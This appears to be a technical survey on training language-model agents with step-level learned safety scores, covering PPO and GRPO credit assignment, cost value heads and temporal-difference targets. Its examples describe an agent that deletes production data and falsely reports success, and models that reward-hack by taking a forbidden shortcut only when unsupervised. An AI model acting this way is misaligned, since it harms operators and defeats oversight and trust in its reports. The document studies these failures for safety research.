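# Step-Level Learned Safety Scores as Dense Reward in Language-Model Agent Training

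## Why one harm label per episode gives a weak training signal

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call web services. It reads the results and continues until it finishes the task or gives up. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Harm is hard to fit into this scheme because developers often know only whether the whole attempt caused damage, and they find out after it is over.

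Step-level learned safety scores are a proposed remedy. A separate predictor, trained on earlier attempts, scores how dangerous each of the agent's actions is, and the training algorithm uses these scores as reward during the episode. Researchers call such frequent reward dense, as opposed to sparse reward, which comes only once at the end. Few published experiments test the whole procedure, and much of the evidence comes from related work on agents that learn to succeed at tasks, which doesn't measure harm.

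### An episode that ends in harm

An episode is one complete run of an agent on a task. A step is one turn of the agent, usually containing one tool call. A step can be hundreds of tokens long, where a token is a word or word fragment that the model generates one at a time. The prefix is everything in the episode up to a given step. The policy is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step given the prefix.

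Suppose an operator tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent lists disk usage (step 1), opens a directory (step 2), gains write access to a production volume, meaning storage that a live service depends on (step 3), skips the check for a backup (step 4), deletes the wrong data (step 5) and reports success (step 6). The episode harm label, C, is 1 if the episode caused harm and 0 otherwise. Here C = 1, and the label arrives only after step 6.

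The example is invented, but an accident in April 2026 resembled it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, describes a coding agent that misread a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a rental management platform. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent guessed instead of verifying. The hosting company's interface also let one call wipe a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. A single label for that episode would record the loss but none of its causes.

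Six steps is short for an agent episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods divide credit among actions, puts agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

### How PPO and GRPO use a reward at the end

Reward is the number that training is meant to increase. For an agent, it might be 1 for a finished task, minus a penalty if C = 1. The algorithm also needs each step's advantage, which is how much better or worse the step is than the policy's average from that point. A positive advantage makes the step more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size.

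PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is the older of the two common algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) combined this update with a limit on how much the policy can gain from a large change at once. The algorithm divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and gives no extra credit for pushing that ratio outside a band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, the version with this band scored 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with no limit scored −0.39.

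PPO computes advantages using a critic, a second model trained to estimate from each point how much reward is still to come. When the only reward comes at the end, distinguishing good steps from bad ones depends entirely on the critic's estimates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the critic is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of compute, and that scoring only the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

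The same paper introduced GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which drops the critic. The policy attempts one task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with each other:

advantage of an episode = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Every token in the episode then receives that one number. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves the memory an extra model would need, and that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other attempts at the same prompt. The mathematics experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question.

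### The same blame for all six steps

If only the episode above ends in harm in a group of 16 on the disk-space task, GRPO gives it an advantage of −3.87 from the harm penalty alone and gives each of the other fifteen +0.26. The table lists the harmful episode's advantage next to the danger estimate, V_t, the predicted probability, before step t, that the episode will end in harm under the current policy. The estimates are chosen for the example and assumed to be accurate.

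| Step | Action | Danger estimate before the step | Rise in danger over the step | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists disk usage | 0.02 | 0.00 | −3.87 |
| 2 | Opens a directory | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.87 |
| 3 | Gains write access to production | 0.03 | 0.17 | −3.87 |
| 4 | Skips the backup check | 0.20 | 0.40 | −3.87 |
| 5 | Deletes the wrong data | 0.60 | 0.40 | −3.87 |
| 6 | Reports success | 1.00 | 0.00 | −3.87 |

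Steps 3, 4 and 5 add nearly all the danger, yet the agent is penalized as much for listing disk usage as for deleting the data. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that the same problem arises with any reward given only at the end of an episode. GRPO can use such a reward to rank episodes within a group, but not the actions within an episode. *ProAS* (2026), a paper on training multi-turn agents, calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

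Uniform blame is correct on average. The agent also lists disk usage in episodes that end well, where the same step earns a little credit, and over enough episodes the blame and the credit cancel. But this takes many episodes because the updates are noisy. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the noise in an update grows with the square of the gap between the baseline that the algorithm subtracts and the best baseline for that point, which is roughly the expected outcome from there. GRPO subtracts the same baseline at every step, an estimate of the expected outcome from the start of the task. In the example, that baseline is a harm probability of about 0.02, so the gap is zero before step 1, 0.58 before step 5 and 0.98 before step 6.

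In a search task, Jiang and colleagues found that this gap could widen as they allowed more turns. They also report that GRPO becomes unstable over longer interactions, while PPO is more stable but learns more slowly because its critic needs time to become useful. They rewarded task success, so their results are evidence about long episodes in general, not directly about harm. Zhang uses a rough scaling argument to estimate that, with 100 turns and a yes-or-no reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than in a single-turn task.

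Less obviously, a single harm label can also reward unsafe steps when an episode happens to end without harm. A danger estimate of 0.60 before step 5 means that about 40 of every 100 episodes that follow this path and skip the backup check end without harm. Those episodes have C = 0, so in the group above, any of them would receive +0.26 on every step, including the step that skipped the check. If skipping the check also finishes the task sooner and the task reward favours speed, training pushes the agent even harder towards recklessness.

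### Rare harm leaves most groups with nothing to compare

All of this assumed that the group contained a harmful episode. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, which is one group in 63. In the other 98.4% of groups, every harm label is 0 and so is the group mean, so the harm labels contribute nothing to the advantages, though differences in task reward can still change the policy. Groups of 64 would raise the share of groups with a harmful episode to about 6%, but each group would need four times as many episodes, and the rate of harmful episodes would stay the same.

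Task-success rewards have a milder version of this problem. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) ran 100 groups of 8 episodes in ALFWorld, a text environment for household tasks. All eight attempts failed in 25 groups and all eight succeeded in 14, so 39% of the groups had identical rewards and gave no gradient. Because the loss averages over every episode in the batch, these zero-advantage episodes also shrink the update, halving it if they make up half the batch. A common fix is to discard such groups. For harm at a rate of 1 in 1,000, that would mean running about 63 groups to keep one.

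PPO avoids this cancellation because it does not compare episodes within groups. But its critic still has to learn to recognize danger when only one label in a thousand is positive.

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is illustrative, but low rates are realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that models that look safe on one try often produce a harmful answer when sampled repeatedly, so the probability of harm in a single response is small but not zero. For agents, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 found a greater tendency than in GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though at low absolute rates. The successor model, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour when OpenAI simulated over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Such progress makes the end label less useful for training, because a better-behaved agent produces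 fewer harmful episodes to learn from.

Some tasks lead to harm more often than others, which helps somewhat. The disk-space task starts with a harm rate of 0.02, twenty times the illustrative average, so about 28% of its groups of 16 episodes would contain at least one harmful episode. Developers can therefore gain a good deal by training on risky tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system, but every step in a harmful episode still receives the same blame.

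### What a dense signal can and cannot add

A useful dense signal would arrive early, at step 3 or 4 of the example, so that training can act on a dangerous choice even when it led to no harm. *TRCA* (2026), a method for long agent tasks, shows that when every episode in a group ends the same way, as can happen when an outcome is rare, step-level supervision becomes the main way to distinguish them. For example, if three of sixteen harmless episodes skipped the backup check, all sixteen would get the same harm label, but the danger estimates for those three would differ from the rest.

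The signal should also fall on the responsible step, which is difficult to arrange. Opening a directory at step 2 might reveal that the server holds customer records. The danger estimate would then rise even though the agent had done nothing wrong and had only learned about its surroundings. Zhang constructs a case in which two worlds produce the same logs of text, actions and rewards, but the action helps in one world and hurts in the other. No method that uses only the logs can tell the two apart. Zhang therefore treats learned step scores as proxies until someone calibrates them against real continuations or reruns.

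Finally, the step scores have to agree with the final outcome. In the table, the rises sum to 0.98, the difference between the opening estimate of 0.02 and the label of 1. If the scores diverge from C, the agent learns to get good scores rather than avoid harm. Scoring early makes agreement harder because an early score is a forecast. About 80 of every 100 episodes that gain write access as in step 3 end harmlessly, so a heavy penalty at that step would teach the agent to avoid write access even when the task needs it.

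Redistributing the label cannot supply information about harms that never occurred in training or that nobody labelled. If no labelled episode involved a leaked password, C contains no information about leaked passwords to spread over the steps. A scorer built on a language model may generalise from similar cases, but this needs to be tested separately.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned small grid-based safety tests into text and used GRPO to train models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. In one test, a shortcut through a forbidden tile is penalized only when a supervisor is present. The models took the shortcut, and the hidden safety score, which training never used, stayed well below the visible reward. In another test, where visible reward and safety coincide, the smaller models learned to walk into water because dying quickly incurred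 fewer penalty points than wandering. They then tried GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that gives separate credit to actions taken from the same state. The outcome did not change because the models never explored the safe route, so there were no safe-route actions to credit. The experiment tested step-level credit with hand-written rewards, so it does not show how a learned safety score would perform.

### Predicting the outcome or judging the step

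There are two main ways to obtain a score for each step, and they differ in the labels they need.

A developer can use episode labels alone to train a model that predicts an episode's outcome from each prefix. Every finished episode supplies a training example at each step. A step's score is the change in the prediction across that step, as in the fourth column of the table. For harm, the predictor can be a cost value head, a small output layer on a language model that gives the danger estimate. Temporal-difference training lets the head learn partly from its own later predictions. Zhang traces scoring by changes in prediction to RUDDER, a 2019 method that predates language-model agents. *AgentOPSD* (2026) applies a related idea to task success. It starts a running belief at the group's success rate, revises it after each turn, and uses the revisions to reshape GRPO's single advantage.

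This approach needs few labels, but it depends on C. A thousand episodes with one harmful run give the predictor only six dangerous prefixes, all from that run.

The alternative is to judge each step directly with a safety process reward model, which scores the safety of a proposed action given the prefix. This also needs step labels, so a person, a stronger model or a set of rules has to label individual steps as safe or unsafe. *DeepSeekMath* tried the equivalent for mathematics, using a model to score each reasoning step and giving each token the sum of the normalised scores from then on. For tool-using agents, *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used hand-written reward rules for prompts and tools already sorted into benign, malicious and sensitive, and added a trained classifier that checks whether the agent refuses malicious prompts.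 Such rules work when the designer knows the kind of threat in advance.

A step judge can penalise the skipped backup check in the 40 lucky episodes as readily as in the 60 harmful ones, and it can learn from steps that never led to damage. But nothing in its training forces its scores to agree with C. The two kinds of scorer would also score some steps in the example differently. An outcome predictor assigns step 3 a rise of 0.17 whether or not the operator had authorised write access, while a step judge might not penalise the step if access was authorised. At step 6 the damage is already done, so the predictor adds no further penalty, but a step judge could still penalise the false report of success.

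## Training a cost value head by temporal differences

A cost value head is trained from the single label C to estimate danger at every prefix. To train one, a developer collects episodes, attaches the head to a language model, decides where in the text to read its output, chooses its training targets, fits it, and updates it as the agent changes. Most published recipes are for predicting task success, so the developer replaces the success reward with the harm label.

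### Collecting episodes and attaching the head

The developer runs the agent in a sandbox, saves every prefix and labels each finished episode. The episodes should come from the current agent or a recent version, because the danger estimate predicts what this agent will do next.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026), a method for dividing credit in multi-turn agents, uses a two-layer head that reads the policy's last hidden state. This state is the list of numbers the language model computes at each token before choosing the next one. Errors in the head's predictions do not change the language model. Sharing the policy's network saves memory, but every policy update also shifts the hidden states the head reads.

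The alternative is a separate critic network. *Turn-PPO* (2025) starts its critic from a pretrained language model and adds a value head. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the first two of the pretrained model's 28 layers. On household tasks and simulated shopping, this shallow critic led to higher success rates than the full one and cut the median time spent on the critic by about 87% and 91%, respectively. Two layers may not be enough to recognise a production volume from a file listing, since neither task required this.

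A small head can work only if the hidden states already contain the relevant information, and for recognising harm they largely do. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, trained a linear probe, the simplest kind of head, on the internal states of guard models, which developers build to flag unsafe text. On benchmarks of agent behaviour, the probe reached a mean macro-F1 of 80.7 out of 100, against 62.3 for the best open guard model. Missed cases and false alarms both lower this score. With the same data, a readout from a frozen model did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model for safety. Harmful content and unsafe tool use followed nearly unrelated directions inside the models, so a head that has learned to detect one detects the other poorly. However, the probe judged whether a trajectory was harmful and did not have to forecast harm at step 3.

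### Where in the text to read the estimate

The head computes V_t from the last token before the agent starts writing step t, which gives one value per step. At that point, the prefix already includes the latest tool output. Chen and colleagues use such a turn-level head, plus a second head that gives a value before every token the agent writes. The token values can distinguish a dangerous argument in a command from the harmless words around it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, combining turn-level and token-level credit produced higher success rates than using either alone.

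Their token-level calculation skips the tool output, because the agent did not write it. It therefore takes the value after the last token of one step from the start of the next step, when the tool's reply has arrived, and attributes any change in danger that the reply reveals to the last token the agent wrote. A developer who wants to separate the agent's choice from what the tool's reply reveals can train the head to give a second estimate after the agent has written a tool call but before the tool runs. In the running example, the estimate might then stay at 0.02 when the agent asks to open the directory and rise to 0.03 only when the listing comes back.

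### One-step, Monte Carlo and mixed targets

A target is the number that training moves an estimate towards. Let c_t be the cost observed at step t. With one label per episode, c_t is 0 until the last step, T, where it equals C. Nothing follows the last step, so V_{T+1} = 0. A discount γ between 0 and 1 gives less weight to later costs. With γ = 1, the estimate remains a plain probability.

The one-step target uses the head's next prediction, and the TD error is the gap between that target and the current estimate:

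one-step target = c_t + γV_{t+1}

δ_t = c_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

The Monte Carlo target ignores the later predictions and uses the observed outcome:

Monte Carlo target = γ^(T−t) · C, which is simply C when γ = 1

The lambda-weighted target, G_t, mixes the two. The algorithm computes it backwards from the end of the episode:

G_t = c_t + γ[(1 − λ)V_{t+1} + λG_{t+1}], with G_{T+1} = 0

Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step target, and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo target. Chen and colleagues compute the target for any λ as V_t + δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, which is equivalent. The table applies all three targets to the disk-space episode with γ = 1.

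| Step | Action | V_t | TD error | One-step target | Target at λ = 0.5 | Monte Carlo target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists disk usage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 2 | Opens a directory | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 3 | Gains write access to production | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | Skips the backup check | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | Deletes the wrong data | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
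| 6 | Reports success | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The Monte Carlo target moves the estimate before step 1 towards 1, and the estimate returns to 0.02 only because many harmless episodes start the same way. One-step targets avoid this but spread the label slowly. If a new head gave 0 for every prefix and fitted its targets exactly, the first pass over this episode would raise only the estimate before step 6, the second would raise the one before step 5, and the estimate before step 1 would not rise until the sixth pass.

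Bootstrapping reduces noise in the training target. Suppose the agent skips the backup check a third of the time once it has write access, and running the check removes the danger. The danger before step 4 is then 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.20, as in the table. The Monte Carlo target for that prefix is 1 in 20% of episodes and 0 in the rest, a variance of 0.16. The one-step target is 0.60 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, a variance of 0.08. The variance halves because the head's estimate of 0.60 already averages over what happens after a skipped check.

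This works only if 0.60 is right. If the head wrongly gives 0.10 there, the one-step target passes the mistake back to step 4. Such errors matter more in long episodes, where *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) found that critics become less accurate further from the outcome. An intermediate λ can also involve more bootstrapping than it seems. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for turns. In a 64-turn episode, the observed outcome would get only 0.95^63, or about 4%, of the weight in the first turn's target, and the head's predictions would supply the rest. They also used a turn discount of 0.95, which would make a harm certain to occur at turn 64 look like a 4% risk at turn 1.

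Some recent methods train the critic without bootstrapped targets. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses Monte Carlo targets instead, and its full recipe matched or beat a group-based method on mathematics while sampling one response per prompt. It still uses a λ-weighted formula for the policy's advantages, so a developer can choose λ separately for the critic and the policy.

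Developers can also reduce the noise in Monte Carlo targets by restarting the agent from a saved prefix several times. *How Much, Then Where* runs four continuations from one or two points in each of 128 episodes, which yields about 850 new targets per training step. If 1 in 1,000 continuations ended in harm, the whole batch would contain fewer than one harmful outcome on average. Four continuations from the prefix before step 5 would contain 2.4 on average. Choosing the restart points can therefore give the critic more harmful outcomes to learn from. *FOCUS* (2026) chooses restart points for task success, sampling from the prefixes where new outcomes should reduce the critic's error most. For an agent that changes files and databases, each restart also requires a sandbox that can return to its earlier state.

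### Fitting the head and keeping it current

Training minimises the average squared gap between the estimates and their targets. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, is an alternative. With Monte Carlo targets, both losses are lowest when the estimate equals the true probability of harm, provided that harmful episodes appear in their natural proportion. If developers repeat harmful episodes because they are so rare, the estimates will be too high and must be corrected afterwards.

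The estimates should also stay between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues limit their critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, and a head can do the same for danger with an output function bounded to that interval. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) trains a safety critic outside language models. When that critic is a table, its estimates stay in range automatically, because each update moves an entry part of the way towards a target that is itself between 0 and 1. The neural-network version holds the bootstrapped target constant during each update, so that training reduces the TD error by changing only the earlier prediction and not the later one.

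Each policy update also changes the agent whose behaviour the head predicts. *How Much, Then Where* trains on targets from the current training step and the nine before it. In *Learning to be Safe*, a study of simulated robots, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out that older data can distort a critic's estimates. If an early, clumsy policy followed a cautious action with reckless ones, a critic trained on its data will rate the cautious action as dangerous. They therefore trained their critic on a small, separate store of episodes from the latest policy, and reported better estimates of the failure probability.

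### What the TD errors show about blame

With γ = 1, the TD errors in the running example are the rises in danger already given for each step. They sum to C − V_1 regardless of the head's quality, because each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once. A useless head that stayed at 0.02 throughout would also produce errors that sum to 0.98, but it would assign all the blame to step 6, the report of success.

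If the estimates are accurate, each error measures how much a step and its result changed the forecast, so steps that reduce danger earn credit. Under the assumption above, running the backup check lowers the estimate from 0.20 to 0, an error of −0.20, while skipping it gives an error of +0.40. The agent runs the check twice as often as it skips it, so the errors at that prefix average zero.

The errors also depend on luck. If the agent skips the check but happens to delete the right data, they become 0.00, 0.01, 0.17, 0.40, −0.60 and 0.00. The skipped check still receives +0.40, as it should under a dense safety signal. But the deletion now receives −0.60, as if it had been a safe choice, although the agent took the same risk as before. With accurate estimates, the deletion's two possible errors, +0.40 and −0.60, cancel over many episodes (0.6 × 0.40 = 0.4 × 0.60), but in any single episode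 the error reflects both the agent's judgement and chance.

An action's TD error also depends on what the agent tends to do afterward. Gaining write access at step 3 adds 0.17 because this agent goes on to skip the check in a third of cases. If training removed that habit, the same action would add almost nothing. A TD error therefore applies to one policy at one stage of training, and a developer should not read it as a fixed property of the action.

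### The robotics safety critics of 2020

The method goes back to critics that predict whether a robot will fail. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a network to estimate Q(s, a), the discounted probability of failure after action a in state s. They used a Bellman equation, which expresses a value in terms of the value one step later: Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]. I(s) is 1 if the robot has already failed and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over what might happen next. They set the discount factor γ to 0.7 in most tasks to limit how much a failure raises the estimates for earlier steps. A certain failure five steps ahead counts as 0.17, and one 20 steps ahead as 0.0008. That may suit a robot that stumbles shortly before it falls, but in a server agent, the critic would assign almost no risk to gaining write access that led to a deletion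 20 turns later. The robot avoided actions whose estimated risk was too high. While learning to walk faster, a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as one trained without the critic.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately made their critic overestimate danger. They took conservative Q-learning, a method that keeps reward estimates low for untested actions, and reversed the sign of its correction term. The term then raises the estimated danger of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored data. The robot redraws its action up to 100 times to find one below the danger threshold. Failures during training fell by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, though some remained even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, mainly because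 the critic was inaccurate early in training. Overestimation makes sense when the estimate decides whether a robot may act, but it is riskier in a training reward. A constant overestimate would cancel when consecutive predictions are subtracted, until the final label arrives, but this overestimate varies by action, so it could penalise an agent merely for trying something new.

### When harm does not end the episode

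These critics are built on the assumption that a failure ends the episode. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption and builds it into the target, c_t + γ(1 − c_t)Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), where the factor 1 − c_t removes every prediction after a violation. But language-model agents often continue after causing damage. In the running example, the agent still writes a report after the deletion at step 5.

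The right target then depends on what C means. If C = 1 whenever harm occurred at any point, and a monitor can detect the deletion at step 5, the developer can record the cost there and drop later predictions, as with robots. If C describes the situation at the end, the estimate must be able to fall again, because the agent might still restore the data from a backup. In that case the factor 1 − c_t is wrong, and the cost should be recorded only at the last step. Recording a cost of 1 for every harmful act without the factor gives an expected number of harms, which can exceed 1 and so isn't a probability.

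With only a label at the end, the head has to detect the damage from the text. If the deletion returned an ordinary success message, the estimate might stay at 0.60, and step 6 would receive the remaining 0.40 of the penalty. A yes-or-no label also gives the agent no incentive to limit the damage. Once the estimate reaches 1.00 after step 5, it cannot rise further, so an agent that went on to delete a second volume would incur no additional penalty. Graded costs would fix this, but someone would have to assign them.

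### The danger if the agent did its best

The danger estimate reflects what the current agent is likely to do. A best-effort estimate instead reflects whether harm is still avoidable if the agent does its best from that point on. In the running example, harm is avoidable until the agent deletes the data at step 5. Even after gaining write access and skipping the check, the agent could still go back and run the check or stop. Best-effort danger therefore stays near 0 through step 4 and jumps to 1 at step 5. It doesn't show the rises of 0.17 and 0.40 that the first estimate shows at steps 3 and 4.

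Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail on this idea. They start from a failure margin, ℓ(s), the signed distance between the state of the world and failure. For a shopping agent it is the budget minus the cart total, and for a car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The safety value is the smallest margin the agent will ever reach if it tries its hardest to keep that margin large:

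V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s_t))

Here z is the agent's internal representation of the text so far. A negative value means that no behaviour can prevent failure. The matching Bellman equation takes a minimum where the robot critics had a sum:

V(z) = max over actions of min{ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)]}

If a car will pass obstacles with margins of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9 metres, its value is 0.3, the smallest margin. The sum of the margins, 2.4, would not show how near the car comes to hitting an obstacle.

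Standard learning methods need each round of updates to bring any two candidate solutions closer together, and this equation does not ensure that. Pandya and colleagues therefore use a discounted form:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

With γ = 0.99 and a final value of 0.9, the car's three margins give 0.309 instead of 0.3. A language model produces its action token by token, so the method applies the discount only at the token that ends a turn and uses γ = 1 within the turn, which means a long answer loses no more value than a short one.

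A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned in this way, chose among three steering options to get past two obstacles in a text-only driving simulator. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%, and a guardrail with direct access to the car's position succeeded in 85.2%. A model trained on another language model's verdicts about single actions succeeded in 44.4%, which supports learning from what happens several steps later.

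The learned values overestimated the chance of recovery. The guardrail flagged only 56% of the proposed actions after which its own recovery attempt would fail. The e-commerce result is weaker evidence. The agent had to bring a shopping cart under $50 by removing at most five items. The guardrail and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the untrained version of the guardrail's model succeeded from five.

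Best-effort values suit a guardrail that can take over, because it has to detect when the last chance to intervene is approaching. They also require more information than an episode label provides. Pandya and colleagues trained in simulators that report the margin at every turn, while C records only whether harm occurred, not how close a harmless episode came to it.

### InferenceGuard and Robust Critics

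Two other critics use small heads on language models and target unsafe text. Like the guardrail of Pandya and colleagues, they steer or filter outputs at run time. None of the three provides the reward for training the agent.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, which works on single answers. Its critic takes the language model's hidden states and a running safety budget as input. A separate cost model deducts points from this budget for harmful text. One of the critic's outputs predicts whether any budget will remain at the end of the answer, and the other predicts the answer's quality. Ji and colleagues considered TD learning but chose Monte Carlo targets because these keep safety and quality as separate training signals and let a developer change the penalty for unsafe text without retraining.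 They trained the critic on five sampled answers for each prompt in a standard safety dataset.

As the model writes, InferenceGuard generates several continuations, heavily penalises those that the critic expects to exceed the budget, and keeps the best. On test prompts, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's answers stayed within budget, as did 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. The title's "almost surely safe" refers to a proof about an optimal policy, and the Alpaca result shows that the practical search does not achieve that guarantee. The cost model that defined safety in training also judged the test answers, so the figures do not show whether people would agree with its judgements.

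*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) comes closer to the cost value head. It trains a linear head on a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, using one-step TD targets from stored conversations. The user in these conversations may be an attacker who gradually reveals their real aim. At each turn the model writes several guesses about the user's intent, the head scores them, and the system picks one at random, with higher-scoring guesses more likely to be chosen. The reward gives a point for helping a benign user and a point for a safe reply, so the head predicts future reward rather than the probability of harm.

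A second TD-trained critic tracks how far each guess's reward exceeds the lowest reward among the sampled guesses, and the full system combines its score with the first critic's. Another critic then chooses among candidate replies. It learns each token's contribution by masking one or two tokens at a time and measuring how the reply's reward changes.

In simulated medical conversations, the full system resisted 62.5% of attacks and completed 95.0% of benign requests. A model of similar size with adversarial training resisted slightly more attacks, 65.0%, but completed only 80.0% of benign requests. When the critics were used to choose among outputs of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, they raised its resistance in the medical conversations from 45.9% to 75.5%, while completion of benign requests fell from 99.0% to 96.2%. But the reward arrived at every turn, so training the head did not require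 propagating a single end label back through a long episode. Belaire and colleagues mention using such a critic to train the language model only as a possible next step.

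## How value errors arise and spread over long text episodes

When lambda is below 1, an error in a cost value head's estimate at one step can spread to earlier steps. How much damage this does depends on the length of the episode, lambda, what the text leaves out and how rare harmful episodes are.

### How slowly one label moves back

Under one-step targets, a new head needed six passes over the six-step disk-space episode before its estimate for step 1 moved at all. That count assumed that the head fits each target exactly. Real training moves an estimate only part of the way at each update, by a fraction α called the learning rate. If the head stores a separate estimate for every prefix, each pass over a harmful episode does this:

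new V_t = (1 − α)V_t + αV_{t+1}, with the label 1 in place of V_{t+1} at the last step

If all estimates start at 0, then after k passes the estimate d steps from the end equals the probability of getting at least d heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. With α = 0.1, the estimate before the first of 50 steps takes about 500 passes to reach 0.5. With Monte Carlo targets, every estimate in the episode reaches 0.5 in seven passes.

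*RUDDER* (2018) measured the effect on artificial tasks with delayed rewards. One-step Q-learning, which updates an action's value from the estimate at the next step, had an average learning time of about 66,000 at a delay of 10 and 467,000 at a delay of 40. Monte Carlo learning took about 11,000 and 57,000 at the same delays. RUDDER's method, which moves the reward to the steps where a prediction of the final return changes, took between about 3,000 and 4,200 for delays up to 35.

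A neural network spreads the label faster than a table does, because an update on one prefix also changes the estimates for similar ones. But the agent keeps changing, so old episodes soon stop reflecting its current behavior. *How Much, Then Where* keeps its targets for ten training steps, far fewer than 500 passes.

### How much weight the real outcome keeps

A larger λ puts the observed outcome into every step's target at once, but with less weight at earlier steps. Its weight in the target for step t is λ^(T−t), where T − t is the number of later steps. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same weight for the policy's advantage.

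| Lambda | Weight at the first of 50 turns | Weight at the first of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00002 | less than 10^−96 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | less than 10^−22 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same lambda therefore covers a much shorter stretch of an episode when the critic counts tokens than when it counts turns. To keep a weight of 0.08 at the first of 1,000 tokens, lambda would have to be about 0.9975, and a 50-turn episode usually has far more than 1,000 tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes lambda's reach as 1/(1 − λ). A lambda of 0.95 per token reaches 20 tokens, which may not cover a single tool call, while 0.80 per turn reaches five turns.

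Their data also suggest that turns are the natural unit. In 2,048 episodes from a search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's values within an episode.

### Bias from the head's starting point

*VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance recipe for training reasoning models with a critic, attributes one failure of PPO on long mathematical answers to the way developers initialise the critic. The analysis comes from Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*

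Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score an answer only at its final token and tends to give unfinished text a lower score. Its value estimates therefore start too low and rise along the answer even when the expected reward has not. Each rise produces a positive TD error, and because the advantage adds up later TD errors, the earliest tokens get the most undeserved credit. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model this way, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. According to *VAPO*, a lambda of 0.95 can worsen the bias, because almost none of the real reward reaches the early tokens and the critic learns mostly from its own biased estimates.

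A cost value head that starts from a classifier of finished transcripts could have the same fault. Suppose the true danger stays at 0.12 until the outcome of a 50-step episode arrives, but the head's estimate is 0.02 before step 1 and rises by 0.002 at every step. No step changes the danger, so the average advantage should be 0 at each one. With λ = 0.95, the average advantage computed from the head's estimates is instead 0.037 at the first step and 0.002 at the last.

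A penalty that is the same for every action at a prefix cancels on average and favours none of them. The bias changes behaviour when actions differ in how far they take the episode along the rising curve. In mathematics, finishing early brings the real reward, while continuing leads to unfinished text that the critic undervalues, which fits the shorter answers. With harm, the agent would instead learn to prolong its episodes, because finishing exposes it to the true danger of 0.12, while continuing leads to a prefix that the head rates at little more than 0.02. This is a prediction from the equations, not an experimental result.

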